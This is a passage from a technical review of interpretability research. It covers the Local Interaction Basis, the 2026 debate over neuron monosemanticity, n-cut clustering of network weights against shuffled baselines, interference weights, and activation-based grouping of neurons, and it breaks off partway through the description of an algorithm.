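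### The Local Interaction Basis

Learned features are unnecessary if the network has no more features than dimensions and the only problem is that its features don't line up with its neurons. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) tested this possibility by looking for a way to rotate and rescale each layer's activations that would remove directions with no effect on later layers and leave as few interactions as possible between adjacent layers.

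The method starts at the last layer and works backwards. In each layer it first applies principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. It drops the directions with almost no variation and rescales the others to have a variance of 1. Next, for every input $x$, it computes the Jacobian $J(x)$, a table of gradients whose entry $J_{ij}$ is the rate at which feature $i$ of the next layer changes with direction $j$ of the current one. It then finds the eigenvectors of

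$$M = \sum_x J(x)^{\mathsf T} J(x),$$

which are the directions that this matrix stretches without turning. A direction with an eigenvalue near zero has almost no effect on the next layer, so the method drops it, even if the activations vary a lot along it. The remaining eigenvectors become the new axes, scaled by the square roots of their eigenvalues so that influential features get larger values. Because the next layer has already lost its own irrelevant directions, the method also removes anything that affects only those.

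Suppose that in the two-path network $x_1$ is $+2$ or $-2$ and $x_2$ is $+1$ or $-1$, independently. Principal component analysis of the hidden layer finds the two paths because the activations vary more along one than along the other. After rescaling, $M$ is diagonal, with the entry for $x_1$ four times the entry for $x_2$, so the second step keeps these paths. If both inputs are instead $+1$ or $-1$, the variances are equal and so are the eigenvalues, and the method does not favor the paths over the neurons. The eigenvectors of $J^{\mathsf T}J$ give the sparsest possible interactions for a single input, but Bushnaq and colleagues described their choice for a whole dataset as an unproven guess.

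To measure sparsity, they scored every connection between adjacent layers with integrated gradients, removed connections starting with the weakest, and counted how many the network needed to keep its performance. They compared the results with those for principal components alone.

The first test used five small transformers that had learned addition modulo 113. Networks solve this task with waves of a few frequencies, so the expected parts are known. In the middle layer, the researchers found about 14 irrelevant features among the principal components of the five models and only 3 in the new basis. Connections were sparser across the attention layer in all five models, but across the feedforward layer in only three. The new features were no more likely to correspond to a single frequency. A clustering algorithm separated the main frequencies fairly well in one model, but the researchers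 had picked that model as the simplest and tuned a setting for it. They concluded that it didn't work reliably.

The results were better on five small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures of animals and vehicles. The new basis needed fewer connections in every layer of every model. In the model the paper presents in detail, 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough. In each layer, the method also isolated one direction that separated animals from vehicles, whereas principal components spread this distinction over several directions. Setting this direction to its average value for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that the network uses it to tell animals from vehicles. However, the classifiers were weak, only somewhat better than one that works directly on the pixels.

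On the language model GPT-2 small, the method largely failed. With either basis, the researchers could remove 80 to 95% of the connections before the loss (prediction error) rose by 0.1. The new basis did slightly better in some layers, but the results were noisy. Its first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, and most of the others made little sense. The researchers found no evidence of modules. Bushnaq and colleagues suspected that language models do have more features than dimensions, and planned a version that allowed for this. Several of them, including Bushnaq and Dan Braun, then turned to splitting the weights instead of the activations, first with attribution-based parameter decomposition and later with rank-one subcomponents.

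### The 2026 case for neurons

Arora and colleagues argued that earlier work had measured neurons in the wrong place. It had often used a feedforward block's output, which is the sum of all its neurons' contributions to the residual stream, whose coordinates are arbitrary. Using the neurons' own activations made circuits about a hundred times smaller. With a better attribution method as well, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to reproduce almost all of its ability to match verbs to singular or plural subjects. This circuit is about as compact as one made of autoencoder features, and it has no error term.

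Shabalin and Piotrowski reached a similar conclusion by starting from learned features. A transcoder's features can lie along any direction, but in the later layers of many models, those that closely match a single neuron account for more than half of all feature activity. These were also the features that tended to reappear between training runs. However, few features matched neurons in the early layers, and neurons were noticeably more polysemantic once the comparison included their weaker activations. For specific two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did.

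*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata that Goodfire published in October 2026, makes the strongest claim. Neurons in current language models typically compute two weighted sums of their inputs and multiply one by a function of the other, so their activations can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata treats each sign of a neuron's activation as a separate "pole". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained.

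Cammarata thinks researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. In the best-known case, a car feature in the image classifier InceptionV1 seemed to be hidden among dog neurons, but Cammarata reports that no later neuron uses that combination. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. When the network had less room, its neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular kinds, and did not combine unrelated things. Mixtures that look arbitrary often result from gradual growth. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

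Cammarata calls the thesis a working hypothesis and attaches large caveats to the 90% figure, which depends on how weak an activation must be before one ignores it and on what counts as one thing. This matters because, as *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* explains, researchers use "monosemantic" for several properties, including firing on a coherent set of inputs, having a short description and playing a single causal role, and a unit can have one without the others.

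*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron has the same effect in both cases, although its inputs are unrelated. In the cases sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't rule out a neuron playing different roles in different texts.

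### Removing the weakest activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each feedforward block consists of many smaller blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For each token, the researchers kept the strongest neuron activations in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. This means that the model depends mainly on a neuron's strong activations, which are also the ones that people find easiest to describe. It doesn't mean that 92% of the neurons are dispensable, because different neurons are active on different tokens.

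To learn what neurons do, Tigges and colleagues next traced which earlier neurons activated a given neuron and how later ones used its output. They then clustered these small circuits into "modes", or distinct roles. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron studied. Using only this description, a model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. For strong activations, simulating the neuron from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating it. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

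Findings of this kind need a comparison with random directions. Almost any direction in activation space has some inputs that activate it strongly, and a capable language model can often find something they have in common. If random directions did as well as neurons, the neurons would not be special. Tigges and colleagues included random-direction baselines in their analysis of roles, but for their headline figures they compared the modified model with the intact one and the activating passages with random text. The second comparison is fairly easy, since a text about Colorado is easier to distinguish from a random text than from one about Utah.

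*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) compared neuron specialisation with chance in controlled experiments on networks of 4,096 neurons. Randomly reorienting the neurons' weights left at most 0.000025% of active neurons above the main threshold for specialisation, far below the rate after training. Training can therefore align features with neurons, but the experiments didn't measure how often it does so in a large language model.

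### Criticism of the sparsity result

The 2.9% comes from one model, and there are reasons to think it is a favourable case. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that neurons in mixture-of-experts models are significantly less polysemantic than those in "dense" models, where every token passes through the whole feedforward block, but Cammarata found the two kinds roughly similar.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the ablation on 23 open models, 17 of them dense. The post fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed per token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The same pattern appeared in all four dense families. Whether larger models are "cleaner" therefore depends on whether one counts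 the share or the number. A researcher who has to group the units faces the number.

The post also notes that Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. With that expert included, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering algorithm, rather than the router, sorted the tokens. This suggests that some of the apparent cleanness comes from testing neurons on pre-sorted text. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model Goodfire used and was still planning to test the 90% estimate.

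In another LessWrong post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts the results came from and proposed testing on gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. This is a serious concern if the purpose is to predict behaviour in unusual situations, because a description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may fail there. By early December 2026, nobody had replied in the comments to either post.

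The dispute is partly about where superposition would occur. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (MLP is another name for the feedforward block), expects it in the residual stream, because the stream has far more to carry than it has dimensions, but not among the neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. This would explain why neurons can look clean while rotating the stream fails. But superposition among neurons is possible. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense feedforward block to imitate their wide, sparse one, the compression produced it. The dense block had to copy features that were already separate, however, so it may not resemble a network that learns from text ordinarily.

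### Legible units can still be densely connected

Even if Cammarata is right, a neuron with one clear function is not a module. Both neurons in the XOR network have short, accurate descriptions, but the network still can't be divided between them. Similarly, at a larger scale, Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 most important neurons for the verb task and needed about 100,000 connections, roughly 100 per neuron, to recover more than 80% of the model's performance. They could interpret the individual neurons, but there were too many connections for a person to follow.

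In another example, they asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They used attribution to select 257 neurons, picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, and sorted those by hand into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group produced capitals of other states. This shows that groups of neurons can have understandable effects. But the researchers grouped the neurons by the meaning of their descriptions, and nobody tested whether the groups were only weakly connected to one another.

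The 2026 results make neurons the sensible first choice inside feedforward blocks, especially in later layers. Neurons need no second network and leave nothing unexplained in an error term. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that they could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, though they usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers. The residual stream has no neurons, so researchers still need rotated directions or learned features there. Older architectures may need them too. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components were more complete and easier to interpret than neurons in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Researchers can check the choice for a particular network with Saha and colleagues' nested test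 of neurons, rotations and more general linear maps.

A neuron with several modes may belong to one module on some inputs and to another on others. A method that puts each neuron in exactly one group will then assign some of its activity to the wrong module, even if the neuron is described accurately. Splitting such neurons into their modes before grouping might help, but it would also create more units, and Arora and colleagues already consider their circuits too large to read without a principled way to cluster the neurons.

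## Grouping neurons by the strength of their connections

Once the units are chosen, the most direct way to group them is by the weights that connect them. This requires only a copy of the network, with no data or list of functions. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) developed a version that later studies have reused and criticised. This method turns the network into a graph, searches for the partition with the best score, and compares that score with the one the same weights would give if randomly rearranged.

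### The normalised cut

As in the graphs scored with Newman and Girvan's $Q$, each neuron is a node, and the strength $A_{ij}$ of the edge between two neurons is the absolute value of the weight connecting them. For convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, each node is a channel (the map that one filter produces), and the edge strength is the sum of the absolute values of the filter weights linking two channels.

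The normalised cut, or n-cut, scores a partition into groups $X_1,\dots,X_k$:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}.$$

Here $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the edges that leave group $X_i$. The volume $\text{vol}(X_i)$ is the total strength of all edges attached to the group's neurons, counting edges inside the group twice. Lower n-cut scores are better. As with $Q$, partitions tend to score better when their groups have strong internal connections. Dividing by the volume prevents a partition from scoring well just by splitting off one weakly connected neuron, since all of that neuron's edges would leave its group.

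Suppose one layer contains neurons $a_1$ and $b_1$, and the next contains $a_2$ and $b_2$. The edges $a_1$–$a_2$ and $b_1$–$b_2$ have strength 0.9, while $a_1$–$b_2$ and $b_1$–$a_2$ have strength 0.1. The strengths of each neuron's edges add up to 1, so every group of two neurons has a volume of 2. Putting the $a$'s in one group and the $b$'s in the other cuts only the two weak edges, which have a total strength of 0.2. Each group contributes $0.2/2=0.1$, so the n-cut is 0.2. Grouping $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $b_1$ with $a_2$ cuts the two strong edges and gives an n-cut of 1.8. Grouping by layer cuts all four edges and gives an n-cut of 2.0, the maximum for two groups.

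The n-cut is easier to interpret when divided by the number of groups, $k$. If we pick a group at random, then pick one of the connections attached to its neurons, with stronger connections more likely to be picked, the n-cut divided by $k$ is the probability that this connection leads out of the group. For the best grouping of the four neurons, this probability is 10%.

### Spectral clustering

Finding the partition with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, so for a real network researchers settle for an approximation. Spectral clustering replaces the yes-or-no question of which group a neuron belongs to with a set of continuous coordinates, which are easy to compute. It uses the matrix

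$$L_{\text{norm}} = D^{-1}(D - A),$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix holding each neuron's total edge strength. An eigenvector of this matrix assigns one number to each neuron, and if its eigenvalue is small, strongly connected neurons receive similar numbers. The algorithm takes the $k$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, uses them as $k$ coordinates for each neuron, and sorts the resulting points into $k$ groups with k-means, a standard method that gathers points around $k$ centres.

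For the four neurons, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.2, 1.8 and 2. The first eigenvector gives every neuron the same number, so it doesn't help divide them. The second gives $+1$ to both $a$'s and $-1$ to both $b$'s, which is the right division. The last three eigenvalues equal the three n-cuts above only because the example is symmetrical. In a real network the coordinates are spread out, and the boundaries k-means draws may not give the best partition.

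### The shuffled baseline

Any variation in the size of the weights helps the algorithm find a low n-cut, because it can cut weak edges and keep strong ones. Pruning helps even more, because it sets the smallest weights to zero. So a low n-cut may reflect only the mix of strong and weak weights, rather than how training arranged them.

To separate the two, Filan and colleagues randomly rearranged the weights within each layer, clustered the shuffled network, and repeated this at least 50 times. They call a network relatively clusterable if its n-cut is low compared with those of its own shuffles. The correction is large. In their networks for recognising handwritten digits (MNIST), pruning 90% of the weights lowered the average n-cut of the shuffles from about 10.2 to 9.2, even though the shuffles have no learned arrangement.

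### Which networks beat their shuffles

The group's first paper on the subject was *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020). They trained fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and pruned 90% of the weights. They then divided each network's neurons into four groups and compared its n-cut with those of 320 copies with shuffled weights. Seven of the ten networks trained on MNIST had a lower n-cut than all their shuffled copies, as did all ten trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Only one of the ten trained on CIFAR-10 did, and five had a higher n-cut than all their shuffled copies. The CIFAR-10 networks classified only 42% of test images correctly.

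Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, raised the counts to ten, ten and nine. The researchers had thought it might lower them, because it discourages a neuron from relying on only a few others.

In absolute terms, the separation was slight. The average n-cuts for the three datasets, with and without dropout, ranged from 1.7 to 2.1. With four groups, 43 to 52% of a typical group's connection strength linked it to other groups, compared with about 60% before training. The paper describes the networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

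The 2021 study used twelve groups and a wider range of networks, including well-known image classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each row of the table shows averages over five networks, except the rows for ImageNet classifiers, which each show a single network with 100 shuffles.

| Network | N-cut | Average n-cut of its shuffles | Beat every shuffle |
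|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Same, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Same, pruned, with dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 10.69 | 10.67 | 0 of 5 |
| Same, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 8.19 | 3.82 | 0 of 5 |
| Same, pruned, with dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 7.80 | 8.21 | Yes |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4.13 | 4.19 | Yes |
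| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 2.91 | 2.94 | Beat 99 of 100 |

The fully connected networks were reliably easier to divide than copies with shuffled weights, but the small convolutional networks were not. The VGG networks were easier to divide than their shuffled copies only with both pruning and dropout; with neither, shuffling the weights made them far easier to divide. Penalties on large weights had erratic effects. They sometimes left a few neurons almost disconnected from the rest, which gave an n-cut near zero. Filan and colleagues retrained the network in those cases because they felt the score did not describe most of it.

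A lower n-cut than every shuffle also doesn't show that a network's groups are well separated. ResNet-50's n-cut is many standard deviations below those of its shuffles, but only 1.4% lower. About 34% of the connection strength in a typical group leads out of it, compared with about 35% after shuffling. Inception-V3 has a much lower n-cut than the other networks, probably because its designers built it from parallel branches. Shuffling hardly changes its n-cut.

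The number of groups matters too. Results for pruned fully connected networks were similar with four, seven, ten or twelve groups, but with two groups, none of the 40 networks divided more cleanly than its shuffled versions. A likely reason is that the best way to cut a deep network in two is between early and late layers. Shuffling within layers leaves the total strength between two layers unchanged, so the same cut works equally well on the shuffled networks. Anyone looking for mechanisms that run in parallel should therefore check that the groups are not just stacks of adjacent layers.

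### What in training lowers the n-cut

The optimiser alone doesn't appear to produce clusters. Filan and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels. The networks could not learn the labels, and none of the pruned networks was more clusterable than its shuffled versions, even after a thousand passes through the data instead of twenty. Networks trained without dropout on only 3,000 noise images memorised every label, and all ten were more clusterable than their shuffled versions. Memorising noise involves no meaningful sub-tasks, so a network can be relatively clusterable without containing parts that a person would recognise.

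Pruning might also have created the clusters by determining which connections survived. The researchers tested this by shuffling only the non-zero weights, which keeps the pattern of surviving connections. The resulting networks were easier to divide than networks with all their weights shuffled, including the zeros, so the pattern accounts for some of the effect. But the trained networks were easier to divide than either kind of shuffled network.

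Another experiment tested whether independent sub-tasks encourage clusters. Each image showed two digits side by side. In one version the digits were the same and the network had to name the digit. In the other they were chosen independently and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, which requires reading each half separately. After pruning, the n-cuts of the networks that added were 0.72 below those of their shuffles, compared with 0.11 for the networks that named the digit. With pictures of clothing, whose categories are numbered, the two tasks differed much less (0.41 against 0.35). A further test mixed digits with pictures of vertical lines to see whether a network would use separate regions for each kind of input, and the n-cuts were between those for digits alone and lines alone. These results are at best suggestive evidence that clusters follow the structure of the task.

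Researchers can also train for clusterability directly. A network is easy to divide if the first few eigenvalues of $L_{\text{norm}}$ are small, so Filan and colleagues added the second, third and fourth to the loss of a small digit classifier. In pruned networks, this lowered the average n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51 and raised the share of networks with a lower n-cut than all their shuffled versions from four in ten to seven in ten. Test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. Without pruning, accuracy stayed about the same and the average n-cut fell from 10.02 to 8.93, but the shuffled versions averaged 8.14, so the penalty had mostly changed the mix of strong and weak weights.

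Another method takes less computation because it acts only before training. The researchers gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random, then multiplied the initial weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6 and those between neurons with different tags by 0.6. After ordinary training and pruning on MNIST, the n-cut was 5.75, compared with 9.20 for the shuffles, and accuracy did not fall. The method worked much less well in convolutional networks. Since the tags had nothing to do with digits, strong clusters can come from the starting weights, and a low n-cut does not prove that the task has parts.

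### Whether the clusters specialise

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether such clusters do anything distinctive. They divided image classifiers into 16 or 32 clusters, split each cluster by layer, and compared every piece with 19 random groups of neurons of the same size from the same layer. The results were similar whether they built the graphs from weights or from correlations between activations.

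They first removed each piece and measured the loss of accuracy. Unusually many pieces were highly important, but the typical piece was not always more important than a random group. On a scale from 0 to 2, where 1 means as important as a random group, whole-network clusters built from weights averaged 1.21 in VGG-16 and 1.12 in fully connected networks, but 0.93 in ResNet-18, 0.84 in small convolutional networks and 0.68 in VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10. The method is better at finding a few important groups than at dividing a whole network into important parts.

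Next the researchers tested whether each piece was coherent, meaning that its neurons respond to related things. If a piece handled particular classes, such as trucks, removing it should reduce accuracy on those classes much more than on others. They found almost no sign of this, and on average the pieces were less class-specific than random groups. They also generated an image to activate all the neurons in a piece as strongly as possible, reasoning that one image can do this only if the neurons detect related features. By this measure, the pieces were usually more coherent than random groups.

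The image test is weaker evidence than it looks when clusters are built from weights. Neurons in the same layer end up in the same cluster largely because they connect strongly to the same neurons in neighbouring layers, so an image that activates the shared earlier neurons will tend to drive the whole group. The score also counts both strongly positive and strongly negative totals, just as the graph ignores the signs of weights. The test therefore partly measures the connection strengths again. The ablation results are more independent, but they show that some groups matter without showing what those groups do. Hod and colleagues present their tests only as a way to screen for groups worth investigating.

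Later work has mostly been discouraging. Besides Béna and Goodman's finding that modules can be well separated without specialising, there is now a direct test on a language model. Golechha and colleagues adapted spectral clustering to single weight matrices and measured the share of squared weight that stays inside clusters:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}.$$

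With a single matrix, the algorithm can't lower the cut by separating early layers from late ones. An arbitrary division into $k$ equal clusters would score about $1/k$. For Pythia-70m, a small language model, the score was 0.60 with two clusters, against 0.50 for an arbitrary division, 0.24 against 0.25 with four, and 0.120 against 0.125 with eight. Golechha and colleagues call the clusters in ordinary networks "highly enmeshed". They did not compare these clusters with ones found after shuffling the weights, so even the result for two clusters may be partly due to the mix of weight sizes.

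When they fine-tuned the same model with a reward for high $C$, the score rose above 0.94 for every number of clusters they tried. As in their other networks, the clusters did not become more specialised, but this training had a practical benefit. In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, they pruned every connection that a given class did not need, and the remaining circuits were on average 61% larger in the ordinary network than in the clustered one. Only 1,024 of the classifier's 271,424 parameters linked different clusters, so removing those links can't explain the difference.

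### Rescaling a neuron changes the graph

Many networks use the ReLU function, $\max(0,z)$, which satisfies $\max(0,cz)=c\max(0,z)$ for any positive $c$. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and its constant by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ therefore changes the graph but not the network's function.

We can show the effect by adding a third layer to the four-neuron example, with $a_3$ and $b_3$ connected to the second layer in the same pattern of 0.9 and 0.1. Separating the $a$'s from the $b$'s still gives an n-cut of 0.2. Rescaling $a_2$ by a factor of 100 changes its incoming weights to 90 and 10 and its outgoing weights to 0.009 and 0.001. The n-cut for the same grouping then rises to 0.79, while putting $a_1$, $b_1$ and $a_2$ in one group and the rest in the other gives 0.34. The wrong division would now score better, even though the network computes exactly what it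 did before.

Filan and colleagues recognised that a network trained for clusterability could lower the penalty by rescaling its neurons without becoming more modular. After every training step, they therefore rescaled each hidden neuron so that its incoming weights and constant, taken as one vector, had length $\sqrt2$, and adjusted the outgoing weights to compensate. They describe this step only for training with the penalty, not for measuring ordinary networks. Shuffling the weights does not correct for scale, because it mixes one neuron's unusually large weights with those of other neurons and so destroys the differences in scale along with any modules. A researcher using the method should put all neurons on a common scale before clustering, and distrust groups that change when the neurons are rescaled.

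### Large weights that do almost nothing

A convention can deal with rescaling. A deeper difficulty is that a large weight may have no real role in what the network does. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider such weights a central obstacle to understanding a model as a whole instead of one example at a time.

Superposition can create such connections. In the earlier layer that stored three features in two dimensions, the directions of any two features had a dot product of −½. This had no effect when only one feature was active, but a graph of absolute weights would include an edge of strength 0.5 from each feature to the reading of each other feature, half the strength of the edge to its own reading.

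The problem is especially relevant to transformers, where neurons in different layers are connected only through the residual stream. A researcher therefore has to compute a "virtual weight" for each pair of neurons, which measures how strongly the first neuron's contribution to the stream affects the second. Since the stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons, these virtual weights can't all vary independently.

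In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied interference weights in a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced its feedforward neurons with 4,096 transcoder features and calculated the virtual weights among tokens, positions, features and output scores. The model's 2.9 million parameters became about 331 million virtual weights. They define interference weights as the virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour, and use two scores to find them.

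The first score, effectiveness, estimates how much the model's predicted probabilities would change without the weight. For a virtual weight $w$ leading to the output score of token $j$, it is

$$\tfrac12\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[s^2\, p_j (1-p_j)\right],$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source unit, $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. A weight can be large and still score close to zero if token $j$ is never a plausible continuation when the source is active. The second score, helpfulness, is the average rise in the model's loss when the researchers remove the weight. A negative value means that the model predicts better without it.

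In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the model correctly predicts a final "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the output favours "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the best weights from "IN", and its small effect is harmful. Clustering by absolute weight would treat it as the strongest direct link between "IN" and any output.

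The size of a connection can also be misleading when two large contributions cancel. One feature fires on line breaks in computer code, and its largest positive inputs come from a token's position in the text. These inputs arrive both directly and through attention, but their sum is nearly constant, so position has almost no effect on when the feature fires. The important weights are negative and stop the feature from firing on other kinds of blank space.

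For a feature that fires on Chinese text, the largest weights were helpful and made obvious sense. Across the whole model, though, effectiveness was a much better guide than size to which weights could be removed. The loss started at 3.38 nats per token (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised it by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The great majority of the most effective weights were helpful, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed together in the middle of the range.

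Removing interference weights did not make the model simple. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, which implies more than a hundred million helpful weights in a one-layer model. But the researchers estimated that 2.4% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, while preserving 99% would take 13.6% of them. They suspect that so many connections remain because of the choice of units, and that a better set of units would need fewer.

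The study covers one tiny model, and Turner and colleagues did not try to group its units. It also does not overturn the results for image classifiers without a residual stream, where each edge is a weight that training could adjust separately. Still, it gives a strong reason not to cluster a language model's units by the size of their virtual weights. Effectiveness would be a more sensible edge strength, but it takes too much computation to measure for most connections in a large model. It also depends on which units are active on which inputs, so a researcher who uses it is no longer dividing the network from its weights alone.

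## Grouping units by how they respond to data

A researcher can run a network on many inputs, record how each unit behaves, and group the units that behave alike, instead of reading the network's weights. A large weight that never carries a signal doesn't affect the groups. Rescaling a neuron doesn't affect them either if the measure of similarity ignores scale, as correlation does. The groups do depend on the inputs and the measure of similarity that the researcher chooses.

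### Upstream and downstream similarity

Two neurons can be alike because the same things drive them, or because they have the same effects. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, call the first upstream similarity and the second downstream similarity. In a layer of only four neurons, the two can give completely different groups:

$$h_1 = h_2 = x_1, \qquad h_3 = h_4 = x_2, \qquad y_1 = h_1 + h_3, \qquad y_2 = h_2 + h_4.$$

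If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent, the upstream groups are $\{h_1,h_2\}$ and $\{h_3,h_4\}$, because the neurons in each pair copy the same input. The downstream groups are $\{h_1,h_3\}$ and $\{h_2,h_4\}$, because the neurons in each pair feed the same output. The first grouping has a modularity $Q$ of 0.5, the maximum for two groups, in a graph whose edge strengths are the upstream similarities. The second grouping also scores 0.5 when the edge strengths are the downstream similarities. Finding where the network holds $x_1$ requires the upstream groups, and disabling $y_1$ requires the downstream ones.

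Lange and colleagues used two measures of each kind. The upstream measures are

$$S^{\text{cov}}_{ij} = \big|\operatorname{Cov}(h_i,h_j)\big|, \qquad S^{\text{in}}_{ij} = \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x}\Big]\Big|.$$

The first is high if the two neurons' activations rise and fall together (or in opposition) across the data, and the second if they are sensitive to the same small changes in the input. Covariance misses non-linear relationships, which mutual information would detect. The downstream measures are

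$$S^{\text{out}}_{ij} = \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_i}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\Big]\Big|, \qquad S^{\text{hess}}_{ij} = \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}\Big]\Big|.$$

The first measure is high if the two neurons push the outputs in the same or opposite directions. The second measure is high if one neuron's effect on the loss $L$ depends on the other neuron's activation. Each measure also has a scale-corrected version, which makes eight in all.

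The researchers trained 270 small networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and discarded 21 that performed poorly. In each layer they searched for the grouping with the highest $Q$, a search that also determines the number of groups. They expected the eight measures to agree roughly on which neurons belonged together. The upstream measures mostly agreed with one another, as did the downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other.

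The same analysis of 500 untrained networks showed much of the agreement among the downstream measures, so that part of the agreement can't be a sign of anything the networks learned. The agreement among the upstream measures appeared only with training. Training also slightly narrowed the gap between the two families of measures.

Dropout raised $Q$ more than any other setting Lange and colleagues varied, although they had expected it to lower $Q$ by spreading each function over many neurons. The number of groups hardly changed. They concluded that dropout makes the neurons within a group near-copies of one another, so that one can replace another that is switched off. This may also explain why dropout made the weights easier to cluster in Filan and colleagues' experiments. A high $Q$ can therefore reflect redundancy rather than a cleaner division of labour.

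These networks were small and trained on a simple task, and they may not have separable parts. But the disagreement follows from the definitions, as the four neurons show, so anyone who groups units by their behaviour should say which kind of similarity they used.

### Sorting neurons and prompts together

In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) grouped the feedforward neurons of whole language models by upstream similarity. They wanted to find sets of neurons that are unusually active on the same kind of text, without choosing the kinds beforehand, so the method has to sort the neurons and the texts at the same time.

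The method starts from a matrix with one row per neuron and one column per prompt. The researchers ran 7,000 prompts through three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For each neuron and prompt, they averaged the absolute value of the activation over all the tokens, then standardised each row to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An entry $A_{ij}$ of 2 means that neuron $i$ was two standard deviations more active on prompt $j$ than its average across prompts. Taking absolute values discards the difference between positive and negative activations, which Cammarata treats as separate poles. Averaging over a prompt discards where in the prompt each neuron was active, so neurons active on different words still count as active together.

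A module $k$ consists of a set of neurons $U_k$ and a set of prompts $S_k$. With $K$ modules, the method looks for the division that maximises $\xi \cdot B$, where

$$\xi = \frac{\sum_k \sum_{i\in U_k,\, j\in S_k} A_{ij}}{\sum_k |U_k||S_k|}, \qquad B = \frac{K}{\sum_k \dfrac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}.$$

The first factor is the average entry inside the modules. Maximising it alone tends to produce one huge module and many tiny ones. The second factor, the balance score, prevents this because it is the harmonic mean of the module sizes, which a single small module drags down.

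There are far too many divisions to try them all, so Yu and colleagues use an algorithm called IterD:

1. Start from a rough division, for example one from k-means.
2. Hold the prompts fixed. Go through the neurons one at a time and put each in the module that gives the highest score.
3. Hold the neurons fixed and do the same for the prompts.
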